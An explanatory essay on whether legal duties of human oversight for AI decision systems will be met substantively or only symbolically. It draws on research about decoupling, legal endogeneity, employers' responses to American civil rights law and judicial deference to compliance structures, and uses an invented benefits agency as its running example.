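# Human Oversight Requirements for AI: Symbolic or Substantive Compliance?

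## Oversight duties, symbolic compliance and the theory that links them

A human oversight mandate is a legal duty to have a person supervise an AI system, or review its outputs, with the power to correct or stop it. Laws in Europe and elsewhere, including the European Union's AI Act, now impose this duty for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a welfare payment or medical treatment. The person is meant to catch the system's errors. An organisation can comply substantively, with reviewers who do catch errors, or symbolically, with job titles, sign-offs and records that show only that there was a reviewer. Sociologists of law have studied symbolic compliance for decades in other fields, especially American employment law. One of their theories, legal endogeneity, gives a reason to expect that symbolic oversight will become normal and that courts and regulators will come to accept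 it.

### An invented benefits agency

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses a model to recommend which claims to refuse, and the law requires a person to review each refusal before it takes effect. The agency gives the job to one reviewer, who sees 400 cases a day. That leaves 72 seconds a case over eight hours without a break. The model is wrong in 20 of the 400.

The agency still has a written oversight policy, a certificate from the reviewer's training course, an officer responsible for AI oversight, and a log with the reviewer's name and a time beside every refusal. Each of these is a symbolic structure, meaning a policy, office, procedure or record that signals attention to a law, whether or not it works. But the reviewer sees only the model's recommendation and a short summary, needs a manager's signature to grant a claim, and has to clear the queue by the end of the day,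 so most of the 20 wrong refusals will probably still go out. Such a person is a nominal reviewer, formally assigned to the task but without the time, information, skill or authority to change the result. The agency has symbolic compliance, meaning it has the structures but has not achieved the law's aim.

Substantive compliance achieves the aim, which for oversight means that people detect and correct errors. The agency would probably need more reviewers, and they would need the claimant's documents and the authority to pay a claim that the model would refuse. The agency would also need to measure its catch rate, the share of the model's wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct. A second team could estimate this by deciding a sample of cases from scratch. A reviewer who catches 16 of the 20 wrong refusals has a catch rate of 80 per cent, and one who catches two has a rate of 10 per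 cent. Yet the policy, certificate, officer and log could be the same for both reviewers, so an inspector who checked only those could not tell the two apart.

### Why organisations keep structures that may not work

The oldest part of the theory is about organisations in general and has little to do with law. Until the 1970s most theorists, following Max Weber, assumed that organisations have departments, rules and job descriptions because these are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. But studies of organisations kept finding that people broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered another explanation for the continued growth of formal structure. They argued that people in modern societies share ideas about what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme.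 They called these ideas myths because people take them for granted whatever the evidence about results. An organisation that adopts the expected structures looks responsible, attracts money and support more easily, and is harder to accuse of negligence.

In their examples, a building's owner needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. A firm commissions econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes, because they reassure investors and, if the plan fails, let managers show that they followed a prudent procedure. The benefits agency's log could likewise reassure the public while the system runs and give the agency something to point to after a scandal.

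Structures that an organisation adopts for the sake of appearance often fit badly with its daily work. Organisations usually respond by decoupling, which means leaving a gap between a formal structure and its purpose. They keep the structure on display but let staff work as circumstances demand. They also avoid measuring results, since close inspection would publicly expose the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals "treat, not cure" their patients, and try to ignore data on cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting bodies, boards of trustees and government agencies tend to accept credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable and certain than inspecting.

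Meyer and Rowan argued from illustrations and ended with hypotheses for others to test, so their paper proposes a mechanism but doesn't establish how common it is. They also argued that where buyers can easily judge an output, efficiency tends to decide which organisations succeed, and structure has to stay close to the work. Decoupling is more likely in organisations such as schools and government bureaucracies, whose output is hard for outsiders to judge. Human review of AI looks similar, since a careful reading of a file and a glance at it leave the same entry in the log. But organisations and their surroundings can redefine an output so that it becomes easier or harder to inspect. For example, an agency that published its catch rate would make its reviewers' work much easier to judge.

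Decoupling comes in two forms. The familiar form is a gap between policy and practice, in which people do not follow the rule. In the benefits agency, the reviewer would select all 400 cases and click "confirm" once. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that researchers' attention to this form has hidden a more common and more consequential one, a gap between means and ends, in which people follow the procedure but it does not achieve its purpose. In this case, the reviewer would open every file and conscientiously complete a checklist, but the checklist would only require confirming that the model gave a reason for the refusal, not that the reason is true.

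Audits are a standard example. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) draws on the accounting scholar Michael Power's account of how audits spread through organisations. The audits do take place, and sub-units grow up to manage them, but employees supply the information auditors want even when doing so is unrelated to performance or makes it worse. The policy-practice gap need not be cynical either, according to the same article, because an organisation may fail to carry out a practice for lack of capacity as well as lack of will. The researchers interviewed the leaders of 200 San Francisco Bay Area charities and found that some of the charities lacked the skills to use the management tools that funders were urging on them.

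An inspector can find a policy-practice gap by checking whether reviews take place. An agency with a means-ends gap would pass the same check and might even be praised. According to Bromley and Powell, organisations with a means-ends gap tend to grow more complex internally, reform themselves constantly, and divert resources from their core goals. In the agency, that might mean a longer checklist after each scandal and less time to read each claim, with 400 cases still to clear.

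### How organisations' answers become the law's meaning

In *Working Law*, a study of American employers and the civil rights statutes, the legal sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016) offers an explanation for why a court would accept a structure that does not work. Organisations come to set the meaning of the laws that regulate them because courts and regulators adopt those organisations' idea of compliance. This process, called legal endogeneity, has six stages.

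1. The law is ambiguous. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work in very general terms. As Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, point out, none of the American equal employment statutes explicitly requires an employer to adopt any particular structure.

2. Professionals frame the legal risk. Executives seldom know the details of the law, so personnel managers, consultants and lawyers tell them how much danger they are in and what to do about it. These advisers have some reason to overstate the danger, as Dobbin notes in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a 2018 review of Edelman's book, because frightened firms buy more compliance measures.

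3. Symbolic structures spread. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, and other employers follow. Eventually these are simply what a respectable employer has.

4. Managers recast the legal duty as a matter of good management, such as risk control or efficiency. Edelman called this managerialization. A law against racial exclusion can turn, inside the firm, into a programme that celebrates diversity of every kind, styles of dress included.

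5. The parties invoke the structures in disputes. An employer's lawyers present the complaint procedure as a sign of fair treatment. The employee, and even the employee's own lawyer, may take it the same way and give up the claim.

6. Judges defer. Deference here means treating the mere presence of a structure as evidence of compliance without examining whether it works. Judges at first just mention the structures, then call them relevant, and in the end infer from them that the employer did not discriminate.

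Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999), in *The endogeneity of legal regulation*, proposed that law is endogenous, meaning that it is shaped partly by the organisations it regulates. Most accounts of law and organisations treat law as exogenous, an outside force to which firms respond. In the endogenous account, organisations and professions build responses to law that resemble the public legal system, such as a complaint procedure with hearings and appeals. Courts then recognise these responses, which brings legal and market benefits and gives other employers a reason to adopt them. In Edelman, Krieger and colleagues' *When organizations rule* (2011), structures become signs of compliance within organisations before they become signs of compliance in court. As a result, according to Dobbin, employers' equal-opportunity measures survive on "evidence that they work in court".

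The theory claims that the structures often fail to achieve the law's aims and that legal authorities accept them anyway. If the structures fail and courts notice, the organisation loses its case and has a reason to improve. If courts defer to structures that mostly work, their deference does little harm. The pessimistic prediction for AI oversight therefore depends on both claims, and each needs its own evidence. An experiment showing that reviewers miss errors, for example, does not show how a regulator would respond on learning of it.

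### Lobbying, capture and evasion

Lobbying and regulatory capture are better-known explanations for weak regulation, and in both, companies also get the law they want. A company that lobbies tries to persuade legislators to write a softer rule. In Edelman's process, the text can be exactly what its supporters hoped for, but people's understanding of what it requires changes afterwards. Regulatory capture occurs when officials come to serve the industry they supervise, often because they depend on it for information or future jobs. A judge can defer without any such tie. Krieger and colleagues found that employees' chances fell further when liberal judges deferred than when conservative judges did, even though liberal judges otherwise tend to side with plaintiffs more often. This pattern would be hard to explain by sympathy for employers.

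An organisation evades the law only if it knows what the law demands and hides that it is not complying. The managers of the benefits agency may instead sincerely think that oversight consists of a trained reviewer and a complete log, because their consultant, their software supplier and every comparable agency think so too. Meyer and Rowan made a similar point about organisations in general, writing that the confidence ceremonial structures produce is "in no way fraudulent" and may be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best in an awkward situation.

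The process can involve bad faith. Dobbin describes executives who adopt elaborate equality measures without intending to change how they hire, and Meyer and Rowan observed that powerful firms, such as car manufacturers, try to shape the legal standards for their own products. But the process can also occur without any of this, which affects what might stop it. Disclosure rules for lobbyists, limits on officials' later employment and penalties for false records would not change the benefits agency's situation, since its records are accurate.

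### What a prediction about AI would need

The theory has been applied well beyond employment. Dobbin mentions insider trading, prison rape and restaurant hygiene, and draws a comparison with the ethics codes that American companies adopted after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. According to Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, American law in fields including the environment, securities and health care reduces or removes an organisation's liability if it can demonstrate "effective" internal compliance structures, although there is little evidence that such structures deter misconduct. In those fields the law itself rewards having the structure, and much depends on how closely anyone checks whether it is effective.

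Still, finding this pattern in other fields is only a reason to look for it in AI oversight. The theory supports a prediction there only if it holds at each stage. First, the statutes would have to leave adequate review undefined. Consultants, software vendors and standards bodies would then have to fill the gap with measures that are easy to document. Reviewer posts, training certificates and logs would have to spread among organisations that do not know their catch rates. Managers would have to start treating oversight as a way to control legal risk or keep cases moving. Finally, when a claimant challenged a refusal, the agency would have to offer the log in response, and the court or regulator would have to accept it without asking how many wrong refusals the reviewer had caught.

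Any of these steps could fail. A legislature might specify how much time or information a reviewer must have. A professional body might define the job by its results. An AI system's errors may also be easier to measure than an employer's motives. Discrimination cases often depend on intent, which a judge has to infer from outward signs, but the benefits agency could have a sample of refusals decided again and count the mistakes. By Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, decoupling is harder to sustain where outsiders can evaluate the output.

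Who enforces the rules could also matter. American civil rights law works largely through private lawsuits, so judges settle its meaning case by case, in response to the defences employers' lawyers raise. A regulator can issue guidance early, inspect without waiting for a complaint and ask for data. *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) argues that firms and regulators construct the meaning of open-ended rules together. If so, regulators help shape the idea of compliance rather than just receiving one that business has already settled, and a regulator that asked for catch rates from the start could push organisations towards a quite different idea of what review involves.

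The prediction is hard to test because judicial deference in employment cases grew over decades, as the structures themselves became common. A few early rulings against nominal reviewers would therefore not refute the theory, but its defenders cannot answer every unfavourable ruling by asking for more time. The early stages of the process it describes offer a fairer test, because they leave evidence well before case law settles. That evidence includes the wording of the statutes, what vendors sell as oversight, and whether the organisations that buy it ever measure what their reviewers miss.

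## How employers answered civil rights law with policies, offices and complaint procedures

Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, forbids employers to refuse to hire people, dismiss them, or treat them worse in pay or working conditions because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It clearly banned turning away all black applicants, but it did not define discrimination. This left unclear whether a company could require a high-school diploma for jobs that people without one already did well, when far more white than black applicants had diplomas. The Supreme Court did not rule on this until 1971, when it held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that such a requirement is unlawful unless it relates to the job. Courts have since worked with two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected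 trait. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but shuts out one group more than others, without a business need for it.

The Act also left employers to decide how to prevent discrimination. Unlike a building code, which may specify the width of a fire exit, Title VII did not specify what employers had to do to make a workplace fair.

Enforcement was uncertain too. An employee could complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Title VII created, and the agency would try to settle the dispute. Until 1972 it could not sue private employers, so an employee whose case did not settle usually had to go to court alone. In the working paper *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints*, Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991) argue that laws of this kind lead employers to adopt symbolic structures because the laws are ambiguous, emphasise procedure over results,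 and are fairly weakly enforced. Such laws leave employers a lot of freedom to decide what counts as compliance, and give them a good reason to have visible evidence of it.

General wording also has advantages. Title VII does not mention sexual harassment, but courts could later treat it as a form of sex discrimination because Congress had not limited the law to a fixed list of forbidden acts. A more specific statute might have been easier for employers to follow but might also have protected employees less.

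### What employers set up

According to Krieger and colleagues, employers mostly responded to civil rights law by setting up policies, offices and complaint procedures and by formalising ordinary personnel decisions. Many adopted progressive discipline, in which a worker receives increasingly serious warnings before dismissal, and had several people make decisions that a single manager might once have made.

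Edelman's 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* traced this growth, using a nationwide survey of 346 organisations to model how they created such structures after the 1964 Act and how the structures became standard. According to *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, the article argued that organisations had to work out what discrimination meant and measure their own compliance. Employers therefore chose both the standard and the evidence that they had met it.

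Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, studied the spread of formal grievance procedures for non-union employees in 52 organisations. A grievance procedure lets a worker appeal a manager's decision to someone else in the organisation. Union contracts had long provided for this, but most other American workers had no such right. Edelman found that how quickly organisations adopted the procedures depended on their closeness to the public sphere, their number of employees, and whether they had a separate personnel department.

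The effect of size has more than one possible explanation, since a large employer has more disputes to settle and would need a procedure for practical reasons. The effect of closeness to the public sphere is harder to explain that way, because a government agency does not obviously have more disputes per employee than a private firm. More outsiders do, however, expect the agency to follow the law visibly. The personnel department matters because its staff read about new law, interpreted it for executives and proposed what to do.

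### The personnel profession and the threat of lawsuits

According to Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, employers in the 1970s hired experts in antidiscrimination law to design programmes because the federal government was actively enforcing the law and it was unclear what counted as compliance. Part of the pressure came from Executive Order 11246 of 1965, which required federal contractors to take affirmative action, meaning active steps to recruit and promote people from groups that employers had excluded.

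Wrongful discharge law, a neighbouring field to civil rights law, lets some dismissed workers sue even though American employers can usually dismiss people at will. *Professional Construction of Law*, a 1992 article by Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger, found that personnel and legal writers made these claims sound much more dangerous to employers than the court decisions justified.

Grievance procedures were one of the remedies on offer. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* compares the personnel profession's literature with employers' adoption of the procedures and with court decisions about them. Personnel writers told employers that an internal procedure would keep discrimination complaints out of court and would help their defence if a case got there anyway, although courts had done little to support this advice at the time. Employers followed it, the procedures became common, and courts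 later began to give employers credit for having them. The article calls the procedures a "rational myth", much in Meyer and Rowan's sense, but one that became more accurate because so many employers acted on it.

This order of events rules out the possibility that employers were copying a rule judges had already made. It does not prove that the personnel profession changed the judges' minds, since experienced advisers might have foreseen where the courts were heading. The advisers also claimed both that a grievance procedure would prevent lawsuits and that it would help employers defend themselves in court. A procedure might have prevented lawsuits from the beginning by settling complaints, even if it was no use as a defence.

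There is weak evidence that internal procedures prevented outside complaints. Most of the complaint handlers whom Edelman and colleagues interviewed said that very few employees who used the internal procedure went on to complain to an agency or a court. But very few people complained to outside bodies anyway. The same paper cites a 1977 survey by Curran in which only 29 per cent of people who reported job discrimination took any action, and only 15 per cent of those, or about 4 per cent of the total, went to an outside body. An employer with a useless procedure, or none, would also have seen few outside complaints, and a personnel manager could easily have credited the procedure for the low number.

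Outside lawyers encouraged the same belief. Krieger and colleagues describe a preventive practice in which employment lawyers assure clients that compliance structures can protect them from liability. Employers therefore heard much the same advice from their own staff and their lawyers, and could see competitors following it. None of these advisers had to show that the structures reduced discrimination, because they were offering protection from lawsuits.

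### Inside the complaint procedures

The interviews behind the 1991 paper give the best view of how such a procedure worked day to day. Edelman and colleagues spent about two hours interviewing each of the people who handled discrimination complaints at ten large employers in a midwestern state, including a bank, two hospitals, a college and a bottling company. Nine of the ten handlers said avoiding litigation was a major reason for having the procedure. All ten said attention to equal opportunity was also good management, and one compared it to recycling, because repairing a working relationship wastes less than replacing an employee.

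For many employees, the procedure had advantages over a lawsuit. Six handlers usually closed a case within two weeks. All ten employers offered a formal investigation, eight offered mediation, and five let people talk a problem over without starting a case. Two handlers said that, if anything, they acted as though the employer had to prove its case, whereas in court most of the burden falls on the employee. Plaintiffs won only 21 per cent of the federal job discrimination cases from 1978 to 1985 in a study the paper cites. An employee who mainly wanted a supervisor's behaviour to stop could reasonably have preferred the internal procedure, and might have got help even where the employer had broken no law.

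The complaint procedures were harder to use than the list of options suggests. Four of the employers would not begin an investigation without a signed complaint, and several handlers said that employees were afraid to sign one. All ten employers had policies against retaliation, but the handlers said that employees commonly feared it. The person deciding the complaint worked for the organisation that the employee might later sue.

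The handlers decided cases by asking whether the employee had been treated fairly, rather than by applying the law. When the interviewer asked whether they used the tests for disparate treatment or disparate impact, all of them said no, and several pointed out that they were not lawyers. Most took fair treatment to mean things like consistent rules, a chance to be heard and an impartial investigation. Only three said it meant consistency with the law.

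Complaint handlers also looked for any problem they could correct, and usually concluded that it was something other than discrimination. One handler, after investigating a complaint of sexual harassment, decided that harassment "had nothing to do with it" and brought in a psychologist to help the group work as a team. The handler said the man "was putting down everybody". In another case, management had not dealt in time with a disabled employee's request for an adjustment at work. The handler blamed poor work assignments throughout the department and saw the employee's case as just an extreme example. Other handlers found personality clashes, or referred the complainant to a counselling programme for staff with personal problems.

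A man who insults men and women alike may not be discriminating by sex, so the handler in the harassment case could have been right about the law as well as about the group. But an employer must accommodate a disability even if it manages everyone else badly too. The handler in the disability case explained how the failure came about, which is useful to a manager, but did not settle whether the employer had violated the employee's rights.

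Handlers chose remedies according to how they had diagnosed the problem. None said their employer had ever paid compensation, although a court can award back pay. Nine had used discipline, from a verbal warning to dismissal, but how often they did so varied widely. One organisation dismissed someone in three cases out of ten, another in two out of ninety. Where handlers saw a personality conflict, they often moved the employee to another part of the company. Some used mediation to persuade employees there had been no discrimination. In one age discrimination case, the handler had already rejected the complaint and brought in the supervisor because the employee would not fully accept the result.

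Nearly all of this happened in private. One company dismissed a man for sexual harassment and told his colleagues only that he no longer worked there. The handler wanted to protect the man's privacy, and other handlers feared that people they had disciplined would sue for slander. Other employees can learn from a public court judgment what the law forbids, and they can cite it. A confidential settlement helps only the person who complained, so the next employee with the same grievance has to argue it from the beginning.

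The benefits agency in the earlier example could handle its wrong refusals the same way. Its staff might quickly pay every claimant who complains and record each case as a customer-service problem. Those claimants would be satisfied, and the agency would avoid a hearing. But nobody would count the refusals as errors the reviewer missed, or look for the same error in the files of people who never complained.

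The published version of the study, *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), concludes that complaint handlers turned civil rights law into "a diffuse standard of fairness" that fitted general ideas of good management. This is an example of managerialization in the handling of individual complaints. According to the article, it may extend the law's reach, since managers start to care about treatment that no court would forbid, but it may also undermine legal rights by making discrimination seem less important and less political.

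Ten large employers in two counties are a small, non-random sample, and the handlers had reason to describe their own work favourably. Edelman and colleagues also could not independently tell which complaints involved discrimination, so they could not estimate how often handlers relabelled real violations. Their finding that handlers did not apply legal standards is more secure, because people who want to look good to a researcher would be more likely to overstate their attention to the law than to deny using it.

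### From civil rights to diversity

*Diversity Rhetoric and the Managerialization of Law*, a 2001 study by Edelman, Fuller and Mara-Drita, traced managerialization in what management writers said about diversity. Krieger and colleagues summarise two of the changes it identified. Writers widened the kinds of difference that an employer should value, and they presented racism and sexism as problems between individuals, such as personality conflicts and failures of communication. Complaint handlers had also treated discrimination this way, but a management article could change how thousands of readers understood the subject, rather than affecting a single case.

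A company can claim success more easily when it counts more kinds of difference as diversity. Suppose its managers are all white men, but some are engineers and some are accountants, and they come from different regions and work in different ways. Under Title VII, the company may need to explain why it has no women or nonwhite managers, but with a broad enough definition of diversity, it could report good progress without hiring or promoting anyone.

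The change of language also had a practical cause. As Kelly and Dobbin recount, the Reagan administration cut back enforcement of equal-opportunity and affirmative action law in the early 1980s. Specialists who had justified their programmes by the danger of lawsuits began to argue instead that a diverse workforce was good for business, and the programmes survived under a new name. If the justification had remained strictly legal, some employers might have closed them when the legal pressure eased, so managerialization may have preserved some of this activity.

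*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a later essay on Edelman's book, also concedes that managerialization does not always harm racial and gender equality at work. But it argues that the priorities of a market economy, together with conventional legal thinking, typically make it harmful. A manager who believes that mixed teams perform better may recruit women even when no regulator is watching. If the teams turn out to perform no better, the manager has little reason to continue, even though the legal duty still applies.

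### Whether the workforce changed

In *Symbols and Substance in Organizational Response to Civil Rights Law* (1999), Edelman and Petterson tested whether employers that had created equal-opportunity offices and policies went on to employ more women and minorities. The offices did not raise these numbers on their own. But employers with an office were more likely to expand recruitment programmes aimed at women and minorities, and those programmes did raise the numbers.

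Krieger and colleagues cite the study as one of several showing that compliance structures are often ineffective, and the research they review suggests why. Many employers gave their equal-opportunity officers no real authority to change how managers behaved. Some introduced performance evaluations and disciplinary rules but did not notice when managers used the paperwork to cover up discrimination. An officer without authority leaves a gap between policy and practice. The evaluations are closer to a means-ends gap, because managers did complete the forms, but a complete file could make a biased dismissal look more justified than it was.

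However, the recruitment result complicates the pessimistic account. The same kind of office could be a symbol in one company and the starting point for substantive compliance in another, depending on whether its staff did something that affected hiring. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), another essay on Edelman's book, accepts that organisations' practices often appear to prohibit discrimination while changing little, and considers when symbolic structures might be effective. Edelman and Petterson's finding suggests that this depends partly on the specific activity a structure supports. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly later pursued this question by comparing programmes with one another. Similarly, an AI oversight officer who has a second team decide a sample of cases again may contribute more to substantive compliance than one with the same title who only keeps certificates up to date.

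Workforce composition is also an imperfect measure of discrimination. The number of women a company employs depends partly on who applies and how many vacancies it has, so a fair employer could show little change for years. A company could also hire more women and still underpay them. Researchers used composition because they could count it, but they could seldom observe whether a particular rejection was discriminatory. Employers and judges had the same difficulty, but an employer's policies and complaint procedures were easy to present in court.

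## How judges came to treat those structures as proof of compliance

A judge can give more or less weight to a structure, such as a complaint procedure, that an employer presents in court. Reference means that the judge's opinion mentions the structure, perhaps only as background. Relevance means that the judge treats it as evidence on whether the employer discriminated. Deference, the last stage of Edelman's process, means that the judge accepts the structure's mere presence as proof of compliance. A judge who asks whether any employee has ever won a complaint under the procedure is treating it as relevant but not deferring to it. In their 2011 study of federal court opinions, Edelman and colleagues measured all three and found that relevance and deference became more common as the structures spread among employers.

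### How the researchers identified deference

The study used a random sample of 1,024 opinions from 1965 to 1999, drawn from the federal district courts, which hold trials, and the circuit courts, which hear appeals. Krieger and colleagues used the same sample in 2015 and explain how the team assembled it. The team searched the legal database Westlaw, found about 51,000 decisions under Title VII and four other civil rights statutes, and took every fiftieth in order of date. They left out Supreme Court rulings because those affect the outcome of later cases, and disability claims because the employer's duty to accommodate made deference hard to assess consistently.

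Law students with at least 100 hours of training then read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of structure. Some, such as equal-opportunity offices, existed to signal attention to the law, but most were ordinary personnel rules or business practices. Judges mentioned some of the ordinary practices much more often. Evaluation procedures appeared in 29 per cent of opinions and formal grievance procedures in 15 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for equal-opportunity offices and 4 per cent for simple policies against illegal conduct.

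The students recorded deference if the judge relied on a structure without considering whether it was adequate. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeal court overturned a finding of race discrimination, noting that the dismissed employee had not used the hospital's grievance procedure. The personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless". The court also accepted that the hospital had dismissed him as part of a staff reduction, although he was the only person to lose his job.

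They also recorded deference when a judge called a structure adequate but described facts that plainly showed otherwise. In *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1998), the company used a formal rating system to decide whom to dismiss. It rated the plaintiff far too low on one criterion, and the plaintiff gave examples of white employees in similar positions whom it had treated better. The court considered all this irrelevant.

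*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), decided just after the sample ends, is a more extreme case, because the judge acknowledged the structure's defects and relied on it anyway. Leopold said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's anti-harassment policy required her to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. She testified that she and several colleagues had been too afraid to complain, and pointed out that the policy did not meet the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines. The judge replied that the guidelines were not binding, called the testimony about fear "conclusory", and ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do".

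The judge in *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986) examined the structure much more closely. The company had refused to promote a woman married to another employee, citing its anti-nepotism policy. But it had often not applied the policy to men whose wives worked there, and had not mentioned it to her until she complained. The policy as written did not prohibit her promotion either, and the judge ruled in her favour.

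Judges who scrutinize an employer's procedures sometimes still rule for the employer. In *Schartz v. Unified School District No. 512* (1997), a teacher claimed that his school district forced him to retire because of his age. The district answered that students had complained about his obscene and abusive language, and that it had gone through its disciplinary steps, from warnings to a last-chance notice to dismissal. The judge considered his objections to how the district applied these steps, found that it had followed them properly, and ruled for the district.

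Krieger and colleagues counted a judge's analysis of a structure as scrutiny even if it was brief and mistaken, so they regard their figures as a lower bound on deference. But the measure may also overstate how credulous judges were, because American judges usually decide only what the parties dispute. If an employee's lawyer never challenged the grievance procedure, a judge who relied on it was following ordinary practice, but the students would still have recorded deference.

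### The growth of deference

District court judges deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35 per cent by 1999. Krieger and colleagues found no deference in circuit court opinions before 1980, but found it in almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s. The earlier finding is based on few cases, because only a third of the sampled opinions came from circuit courts and the average opinion dates from 1990. The sample may therefore have missed occasional deference by appeal judges in the 1970s.

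Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the employee lacked clout, and when the legal theory required them to decide something about the employer that nobody could observe directly. The most common example is intent, the central question in disparate treatment cases. Judges deferred more often in these cases than in hostile work environment cases, where harassment makes someone's working conditions intolerable. This is surprising because harassment law came to make an employer's procedures explicitly relevant, while disparate treatment law does not make them directly relevant. Perhaps lawyers argue about a structure when the law makes it an issue, which gives the judge more reason to examine it.

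Krieger and colleagues describe the inference as a syllogism: employers with formal procedures are rational and fair and would not discriminate; this employer has formal procedures; therefore it did not discriminate. By the same reasoning, a judge would conclude that the benefits agency reviewed a claim properly because the log has a reviewer's name beside it. The first premise is the weak one, and judges seldom state it, so they may not notice that they are relying on it.

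American case law had made the premise easier to accept. In *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978), the Supreme Court said that people usually have reasons for what they do, "especially in a business setting". The Court used this to help employees, reasoning that once an employer's legitimate reasons had been ruled out, discrimination became the likelier explanation. But according to Krieger and colleagues, the same assumption suggests that discrimination is an aberration limited to irrational employers, and so encourages judges to look for signs of rationality. Most federal judges had also held leading positions in organisations or represented large ones as lawyers, and would have been used to seeing personnel procedures as good management.

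### What deference costs an employee

Krieger and colleagues tested whether employees did worse when judges deferred. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a case changes the odds of an outcome when the other features are held constant. The outcome was whether the employee won at least a partial victory at that stage of the case, which happened in 43 per cent of the opinions. The researchers controlled for the employee's race, sex and occupation, the court, the kind of claim, the year and the judge's politics, among other things.

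The coefficient for each structure that a judge deferred to was −1.11. Each act of deference was therefore associated with a fall in the employee's odds of winning something to about a third of what they would otherwise have been (*e*^−1.11 ≈ 0.33). A 43 per cent chance of winning something is odds of 43 to 57, or about 0.75. With those starting odds, the employee's chance would be about 20 per cent if the judge deferred to one structure and about 8 per cent if the judge deferred to two.

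When a judge examined a structure and found it adequate, the coefficient was −1.19, which would lower the same 43 per cent to about 19 per cent. The difference between the two coefficients is well within the margin of error. An employer thus gained about as much from a procedure the judge never examined as from one the judge examined and approved. Judges also deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved, so an employer could expect little extra benefit in court from spending money to make its procedure work.

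If the judge examined a structure and found it inadequate, the coefficient was 4.24, which would raise the chance from 43 to about 98 per cent. A result this close to certainty suggests a problem with interpreting all three coefficients. A judge who writes that a company applied its nepotism policy only to women has nearly decided the case already. The judge's view of the structure and the verdict come from the same document, so it is hard to treat one as the cause of the other.

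### Why deference mattered more with liberal judges

Krieger and colleagues scored judges from −1, the most liberal, to +1, the most conservative, using the voting records of the presidents and senators involved in their appointments. To illustrate the effect of politics, they compared a liberal judge at −0.5 with a conservative one at +0.5. By their coefficients, if neither judge defers, an employee's odds are almost twice as good before the liberal judge as before the conservative one. Each act of deference then multiplies the odds by about 0.2 before the liberal judge and about 0.5 before the conservative one. A single act of deference by each judge therefore removes the employee's advantage from having a liberal judge.

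The researchers suggest that liberal judges may be more impressed by the appearance of due process, since someone who cares about fair treatment might be especially inclined to trust a grievance procedure that resembles a court. The difference between liberal and conservative judges is less certain than the main finding. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance when the researchers used a stricter definition of deference, and missed it again when they separated full from partial victories.

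Another possible explanation is that a liberal judge who usually sympathises with employees may feel a greater need to justify ruling against one, and may do so by describing the employer's fair procedures. Deference to those procedures would then be more strongly associated with employees losing in liberal judges' opinions, even if these judges were no more trusting than others and deference never changed their decisions.

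### Whether deference causes employers to win

In any of the cases studied, the judge may have decided that the employee had a weak case and then mentioned the employer's procedures because they made the ruling look better. Judges write opinions to justify their decisions publicly after reaching them, and Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the reasoning that came before the opinion.

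They argue that judges' politics cannot fully explain their results. If conservative judges were using the structures as an excuse to rule for employers, controlling for the judge's politics should have weakened the association, but it did not. When the team compared opinions by the same judge, which they could do for 198 judges, the coefficient strengthened slightly, from −1.10 to −1.17. A judge's lasting sympathies therefore do not account for the pattern. However, the comparison does not control for the strength of each case.

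Krieger and colleagues also looked at 450 opinions on employers' requests for summary judgment in disparate treatment cases. Summary judgment ends a case without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. When deciding whether to grant it, the judge must draw any reasonable inference in favour of the employee, so treating a procedure as a sign of the employer's good intentions breaks this rule. A judge looking for a safe justification would probably avoid one that could get the decision reversed on appeal. Yet the coefficient in these cases was −1.18, almost the same as in the full sample. The researchers conclude that judges mostly defer without realising that they are drawing an inference.

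This is good evidence against deliberate pretence, but people can also rationalise without knowing it. A judge may sincerely think that an employee has no evidence of discrimination, and feel more certain of this because the employer has careful procedures. Researchers could separate the effect of the procedures from the strength of the case by giving judges case files that differ only in whether the employer had such procedures. Krieger and colleagues cite experiments by Kaiser and others (2013) that come fairly close. White and male participants who read that a company had diversity structures thought it treated women and minorities more fairly, even when they also read facts showing that it had disadvantaged those groups. The experiments show that structures can change people's judgements, although the participants were not judges deciding real cases.

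*Misjudging a Reasonable Jury* (2026) offers indirect evidence about the strength of the cases that employees lose. It compared judges' rulings in a sample of harassment cases with the assessments of simulated juries. The judges had ended 65 per cent of the cases through dismissal or summary judgment for the employer, but the simulated juries would have dismissed fewer than 20 per cent. Demographic differences between the judges and the simulated jurors did not explain the gap. If ordinary people would have let most of these claims continue, it is harder to believe that judges rejected them only because they were hopeless.

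But the study does not show that the employers' policies caused the judges and mock jurors to differ. The mock jurors tended to consider the facts as a whole, while the judges may have underrated the seriousness of harassment that targeted more than one trait, such as a person's race and sex. Judges could underrate such harassment, or fail to consider the facts as a whole, even when an employer had no policy.

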